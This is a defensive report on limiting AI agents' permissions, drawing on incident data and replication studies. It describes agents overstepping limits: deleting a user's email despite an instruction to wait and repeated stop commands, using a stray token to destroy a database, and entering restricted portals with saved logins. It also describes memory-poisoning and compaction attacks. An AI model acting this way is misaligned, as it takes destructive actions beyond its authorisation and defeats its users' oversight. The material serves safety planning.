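Constructed tasks cannot show which failures are common in real use. Collections of incidents are better evidence of this, although people are more likely to report a deleted database than a wrong due date.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the 72 that involved real-world harm, 62 (86%) had no attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records going back to 2022. Of the 184 that involved real harm, 87 (47%) were failures without an attacker. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Wang and colleagues included only incidents in which an agent acted through a tool, whereas the registry also includes attacks on AI systems and cases in which a person acted on a model's output.

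Neither percentage measures how much harm stays within the agent's permissions. An attacker can use access that the agent legitimately has, as in the leak through Cowork's approved domain. An agent can also go beyond its task with no attacker involved, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token it found in an unrelated file. Railway accepted that token, so the account's permissions allowed the deletion even in that case.

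Wang and colleagues also tested what caused the incidents. They rebuilt 96 of them offline, each with a matching version that lacked only the suspected cause. One was the 2025 case in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuilt incident, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests use the live database, while in the matching version the tests use a temporary one. Agents wiped the live data in about half of the runs where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 runs where they used a temporary one.

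Across all the replications, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the matching versions. In another replication, based on an OpenAI agent that accessed Australian government health portals, the agents used a login saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs.

These results favor narrower access, since the same agents did almost no harm once they couldn't reach the dangerous database or login. But somebody has to recognize the hazard before restricting access to it. When Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harm stayed at 83% or more with a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard.

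Requiring the user's confirmation eliminated the harm in the tests, as did tracking where data came from and went. In an office, how well confirmation works depends on the person giving it, and most of the professional testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command.

### What each measure stops

The table applies the five views to the invoice assistant. Each cell gives what the measure stops and then what it leaves.

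| Action | Machine | Browser session | Account permissions | Approval | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading | Stops files going to unlisted addresses; leaves leaks through approved ones | Stops uploads to sites outside the task; leaves the wrong recipient on a permitted site | Stops leaks of data the account cannot read; leaves everything it can read | Stops a wrong file or recipient that the reviewer notices; leaves leaks that look routine | Stops only messages still waiting to go out; leaves every copy already sent |
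| Downloading | Stops a harmful program from reaching the rest of the computer; leaves the VM's cookies and shared folders exposed | Stops downloads from blocked sites; leaves attachments from permitted mail | Stops a thief with the cookie from exceeding the role; leaves the program running | Stops programs the reviewer distrusts; leaves ones that look ordinary | Restores the VM; leaves whatever the program sent out |
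| Changing settings | Stops changes to the computer outside the VM; leaves the online account open to changes | Stops requests that the policy excludes; leaves wrong values in permitted ones | Stops changes that the server refuses; leaves every field the role may edit | Stops a change that looks wrong beside the old value; leaves one that matches a forged document | Restores the old value; leaves payments made in the meantime |
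| Running for a long time | Stops the job at a time limit; leaves errors made before it | Stops repeats above a set number; leaves those below it | Stops errors outside the role; leaves repeated errors inside it | Stops errors in small batches; leaves those in a list nobody reads | Restores records if the copies are old enough; leaves messages already sent |

Account permissions cannot stop a harmful download from running in the VM, but they limit what a thief can do with a session cookie the program steals. If the role is read-only, the thief cannot replace the bank account on the invoices.

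The cell for settings and the machine looks nearly empty because the firm's important settings are in its billing account. For an agent that works on the user's own desktop, that cell would matter much more. Haiku's 77 failures with lasting changes mostly involved startup files and background programs, which a sandbox can protect.

The gym case shows a weakness in the cell for settings and account permissions. The gym's server let any member cancel any reservation, so a separate member account for the agent would not have helped. A browser policy like CELLMATE's could have allowed booking and blocked cancellation if someone had written one for the gym's site. But the policy would have covered only requests from the browser, and the agent's message to Andrew suggests that the agent called the API directly.

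Asking for approval might have worked if the prompt had read "cancel another member's reservation" rather than "improve waiting-list position". Recovery depended entirely on the gym, because even perfect backups of Andrew's own files would not have included the waiting list.

### The missing data

Incident reports would be far more useful if they recorded which permission the agent used. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for the privileges of an agent's tools, but they left it out of their analysis because the sources covered it so poorly. They also left out whether existing safeguards had worked. Zhong and colleagues sorted 290 reports of file misuse by operation, scope and recovery, among other things, and 158 of them described confirmed harm. These categories help an office plan its backups, but they don't show whether a narrower permission would have allowed the same work.

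A good report would state which login or token the agent used, what that credential allowed, whether the task needed it, what limits were in force and whether anyone could reverse the harm. The summary in the OECD's entry on the gym names the model and mentions the security flaw, but not the credential. With a few hundred complete reports, researchers could count how many harmful actions a sandbox would have stopped and how many would have required another safeguard.

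Reports don't show how often agents cause harm, because they leave out the runs that went well. SaaS providers could estimate the rate if agents had separate accounts. For example, a billing provider could publish how many changes agents made under each permission and how many of those changes customers later reversed. These counts would miss errors that nobody noticed and include some changes of mind, but they would come from ordinary use.

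Researchers also need to compare the measures directly on the same incidents. Wang and colleagues have released their replications, so others could rerun them with one measure at a time, such as only a sandbox or only a narrower role. Rerunning the set on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47.

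## Whether the limits last through long runs and daily use

An office can set every limit correctly and still have much less protection a month later. The agent may lose an instruction or pick up a malicious one, its permissions tend to grow, and people switch off the limits that get in their way.

### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, was sorting her email with the help of OpenClaw, the assistant program from the gym case. It had worked well for weeks on what Yue called a "toy inbox", so she moved on to her real one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her telling it to suggest what to archive or delete but not to act until she said so.

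The agent began deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the chat in which the agent searched the inbox 20 messages at a time. It labelled one command a "nuclear option", which would trash everything from before February 15 except what was on its keep list. Yue asked what was going on and repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

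Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete them.

Yue wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, the automatic summarising of an agent's earlier conversation when it grows too long for the model, and that the agent lost her original instruction during this step. She thought a leftover instruction to "be proactive" might also have contributed, although she had already removed every one she could find in the agent's settings files.

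If Yue is right, the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the weeks of success with it showed little about this risk. The billing office should therefore test its assistant on a full-sized mailbox and a full day's work before giving it more access.

### What compaction drops

A summary written for an agent mainly has to let it continue the task. If the agent is sorting emails, the summary needs to show which ones it has sorted, but the agent can keep sorting even if the summary omits the instruction not to delete any.

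Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated Yue's case with an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an older open model. They gave it a simulated inbox and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, they used a scripted message to ask it to continue, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

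The summary dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them. In the other 25, where the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted emails in two. This supports Yue's explanation of how such a failure can happen, though it can't show what happened on her computer.

More capable models also lose rules, but at very different rates. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Both models are now out of date.

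Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. Compaction dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

A rule is safer in the system message, the standing instructions that many agent programs don't summarise during compaction. In tests reported in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), compaction didn't increase rule-breaking when the rule was in that message. It increased rule-breaking by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 points when it was an entry in the agent's memory. After the deletions, OpenClaw apologised to Yue and said it had saved the approval rule in its memory, but that may have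 offered less protection than it seemed to.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. In Chen's runs, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it used its own summaries and 53% of the time when it used summaries written by a DeepSeek model. An office that uses a cheaper model for summaries may therefore make an agent more likely to break its rules, even if the agent itself is unchanged. An attacker can also exploit compaction by planting an instruction to leave a rule out of the summary.

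A simple remedy is to keep the rules separate and add them word for word after every summary. In Chen's main tests, this reduced violations from 30% to zero and added about 47 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). But an agent can still break a restated rule. When Wang and colleagues restated their rule after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

### Instructions and permissions

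An instruction to confirm first works only if every summary of the agent's earlier work keeps it and the model correctly applies it to the next action. If the agent lacks permission for an action, the provider's server rejects the request even if the instruction has been lost or the model fails to follow it.

Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with read-only access. The commands in her screenshot were for Gmail. If the agent had been given a token with only Gmail's read-only scope, Google would have refused every deletion, and losing the instruction would have done little harm. After approving a list, Yue could have deleted the messages herself or used a separate program that acted only on that list.

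A firm's own rules need this kind of support most, because no model has been trained to know, for example, that this kitchen-equipment supplier sends at most 20 reminders per run. In Chen's tests, compaction increased violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 points. The increase was only 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

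*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that programmers write for agents, which found that 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software. The billing office could go through its instructions and ask what would happen if the assistant forgot each one. If it forgets to write politely, a customer may be annoyed. But a ban on changing bank details has to hold even if the assistant forgets it, so it needs to be set in the account's role.

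### Memory that brings an attack back

Many agents save notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. If an attacker's text gets into those notes, it can affect work unrelated to the page or file it came from. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the injected instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites.

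Anthropic warns that the same can happen through project instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents, because the agent reloads them each time it starts. The invoice assistant's VM is replaced every morning, but that doesn't remove any notes it keeps in the output folder or on the agent provider's servers. A forged PDF could lead it to save a note that a supplier has new bank details, and weeks later it would treat that note as something the firm already knew.

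Memory can also make a claim seem more trustworthy than its source. Agents periodically merge old notes, and may keep "the supplier changed banks" but drop the fact that this came from an unverified email. Shah and Kathrotia report this kind of loss in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with how much authority its source had eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

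The safest arrangement for the billing office is to give the assistant no memory of its own. The office would write a short file of standing instructions, which the assistant could read but not change. If the assistant has to keep notes, each should include its source and date, and staff should review new notes before the next run.

A bad note can be hard to remove, because the agent may already have copied its contents into summaries and other notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It found much more research on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting or removing it, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability". An office should therefore check whether it can return an agent's memory to an earlier date.

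### Access that outlasts its purpose

Permissions usually accumulate because people add them to solve immediate problems and have no immediate reason to remove them. If the assistant's list of allowed sites grows from two to eight over a few months, the number of routes for carrying data from one site to another rises from two to 56, even though each addition seemed minor.

A saved credential may also keep working long after the user meant the access to end, as Ding and colleagues note. The manager might connect the assistant to the firm's bank for one afternoon to match payments, then forget to disconnect it.

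The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want systems to check permission at every request. They give a hypothetical example of a customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the agent's scheduling component. Because the agent still relies on the saved authorisation, the attacker can use it to manage customers' accounts and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

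Connectors have a similar problem. Anthropic points out that a tool hosted by another company can change after a customer approves it, so the original review may no longer apply.

A person's approval should also expire. If the manager approves reminders for 20 named invoices, the program that sends them should accept that approval only once, for those invoices and on that day. Otherwise the assistant could use the same approval again after a restart. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording how many times an agent has used each approval, in a log the agent cannot edit.

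The agencies recommend regular audits of changes to agents' identities and privileges. For a small office, half an hour a month may be enough. Someone other than the assistant would list its roles, tokens, connectors and permitted sites, compare them with the month's log, and remove any it hadn't used. Permissions added for a single job should have an end date, so that they expire even if everyone forgets to remove them.

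### Small errors over thousands of actions

After the read-only trial, the office was reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of invoices had serious mistakes. But at 40 invoices a day, a 1% error rate would still mean two invoices with serious mistakes a week, and even a 0.1% rate would mean about ten a year.

Spot checks find such errors slowly. If two of each week's 200 invoices are wrong and staff check 20 at random, they have about a 19% chance of catching at least one that week. On average, they would take about five weeks to find the first error. By then, the daily backups made before the errors began may be gone.

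Automatic checks on every invoice are better suited to this. A program could compare each amount with the supplier's earlier invoices and flag any more than twice the usual figure. It would miss a small mistake in an ordinary amount, but it works as well on the last invoice as on the first and can run before the assistant saves anything.

### How much a deletion cap saves

Faster failures require a limit on how much the agent can do before a person notices. If the agent may delete *r* records per hour, up to a total of *N* before a person has to reset the limit, and someone notices after *t* hours, the loss is at most *v* × min(*N*, *r* × *t*), where *v* is the value of each record.

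Suppose the assistant has permission to delete invoices and mistakenly deletes one every two seconds. All 2,000 would be gone in 67 minutes. At $400 each, the most the firm could lose would be:

| Limit | Noticed after 1 hour | Noticed the next morning (15 hours) | Noticed after a weekend (63 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $720,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| One deletion every six minutes | $4,000 | $60,000 | $252,000 |
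| The same, with a full stop after 20 deletions | $4,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

The hourly limit works well while somebody is watching, but it still allows heavy losses over a weekend. The full stop protects the firm even when nobody is watching, so it matters more for an agent that works overnight. Backups would reduce all of these losses.

The cap has to count deleted records, not requests, because one request can delete many records. The PocketOS agent destroyed a whole database with a single request, which any limit on requests would have allowed. The counter also has to run outside the agent and keep its count after a restart. If the billing provider offers no such cap, the office could remove the assistant's permission to delete and route deletions through a small program that keeps the count.

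The manager can raise the cap for a legitimate job, such as removing 300 duplicates, as long as it goes back to 20 afterwards. Similar caps make sense for messages sent, permissions changed and money paid. Time limits help with failures that nobody thought to set a cap for. If the assistant's token expires after three hours and nothing renews it, the assistant can't keep changing invoices all weekend.

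### Stopping an agent and starting fresh

Yue's stop messages went into the same conversation as the agent's other instructions, so they could work only if the agent read and obeyed them. Killing the processes, which didn't require the agent's cooperation, finally worked.

That method suits an agent on a computer within reach. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, switching off the office computer may not stop it, so the manager should be able to suspend the assistant's mail account and its account in the billing application from her phone. Some services leave existing sessions open when an administrator suspends a user, so the office should test the suspension during a harmless task and check that the assistant's next request fails. A sudden stop can leave work half finished, so someone has to check what the assistant completed before restarting it.

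Starting each task in a new session on a fresh machine keeps several of these problems from building up. The conversation stays short, so compaction happens less often. Wang and colleagues also found that rules survived compaction much more often in shorter conversations, with about 90% surviving in one set of tests at 10,000 tokens. The office can give the rules again at the start of each session, and any malicious program from the previous task disappears with the old machine.

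Products differ in how much they carry over. By default, OpenClaw's sandbox uses one container per agent, but users can choose one per session. Docker offers a shared store of skills, which are reusable instructions for agents. Sandboxes can only read this store by default, but a sandbox with write access can change the skills that others load. An infected skill can then compromise even a newly created sandbox that loads it.

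### Whether people keep the limits on

Little is known about how many people use sandboxes. Prasakis (2026, *SideKernel*) ran an informal online survey before building a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. The 80 respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38%) ran them in a sandbox, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 never had.

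Prasakis treats these figures as anecdotal, and they don't give a reliable rate for users in general. A third of the sample worked in security, so sandboxes may be less common among other users. The figures could be higher or lower for office workers who use agents through a browser or desktop.

Of the people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit didn't justify the effort. Current and former users complained most about networking, setting up their tools again and sharing files. SideKernel is designed to remove these obstacles. Each launch starts a new small virtual machine, shares the current folder with it automatically and brings over the user's Claude settings.

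Sharing a folder is convenient, but the agent can destroy anything in it. SideKernel can also block all network traffic except to Anthropic's servers, but it cannot allow other chosen addresses. The invoice assistant needs the billing application, so it would have to work with the network open.

Default settings matter a lot if most people never think about them. OpenClaw describes its sandbox as "off by default", and its *Configuration — agent sandboxing* still listed "off" as the default in September 2026. Another setting sandboxes every session except the agent's main one, so a user might turn the sandbox on and still have the main session running directly on the computer. The command "openclaw sandbox explain" shows which settings are in force.

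Users of Claude Code also have to turn on its sandbox. Claude's own file tools and connectors run outside the sandbox, according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

OpenClaw's sandbox would probably not have protected Yue's email, because the agent had a working mail login. So the billing office needs to check the limits on the assistant's account as well as those on its VM. Once a month, someone could try to delete a test invoice with the assistant's login and try to open a blocked website from its VM. If either attempt succeeds, somebody has loosened a limit since the last check.
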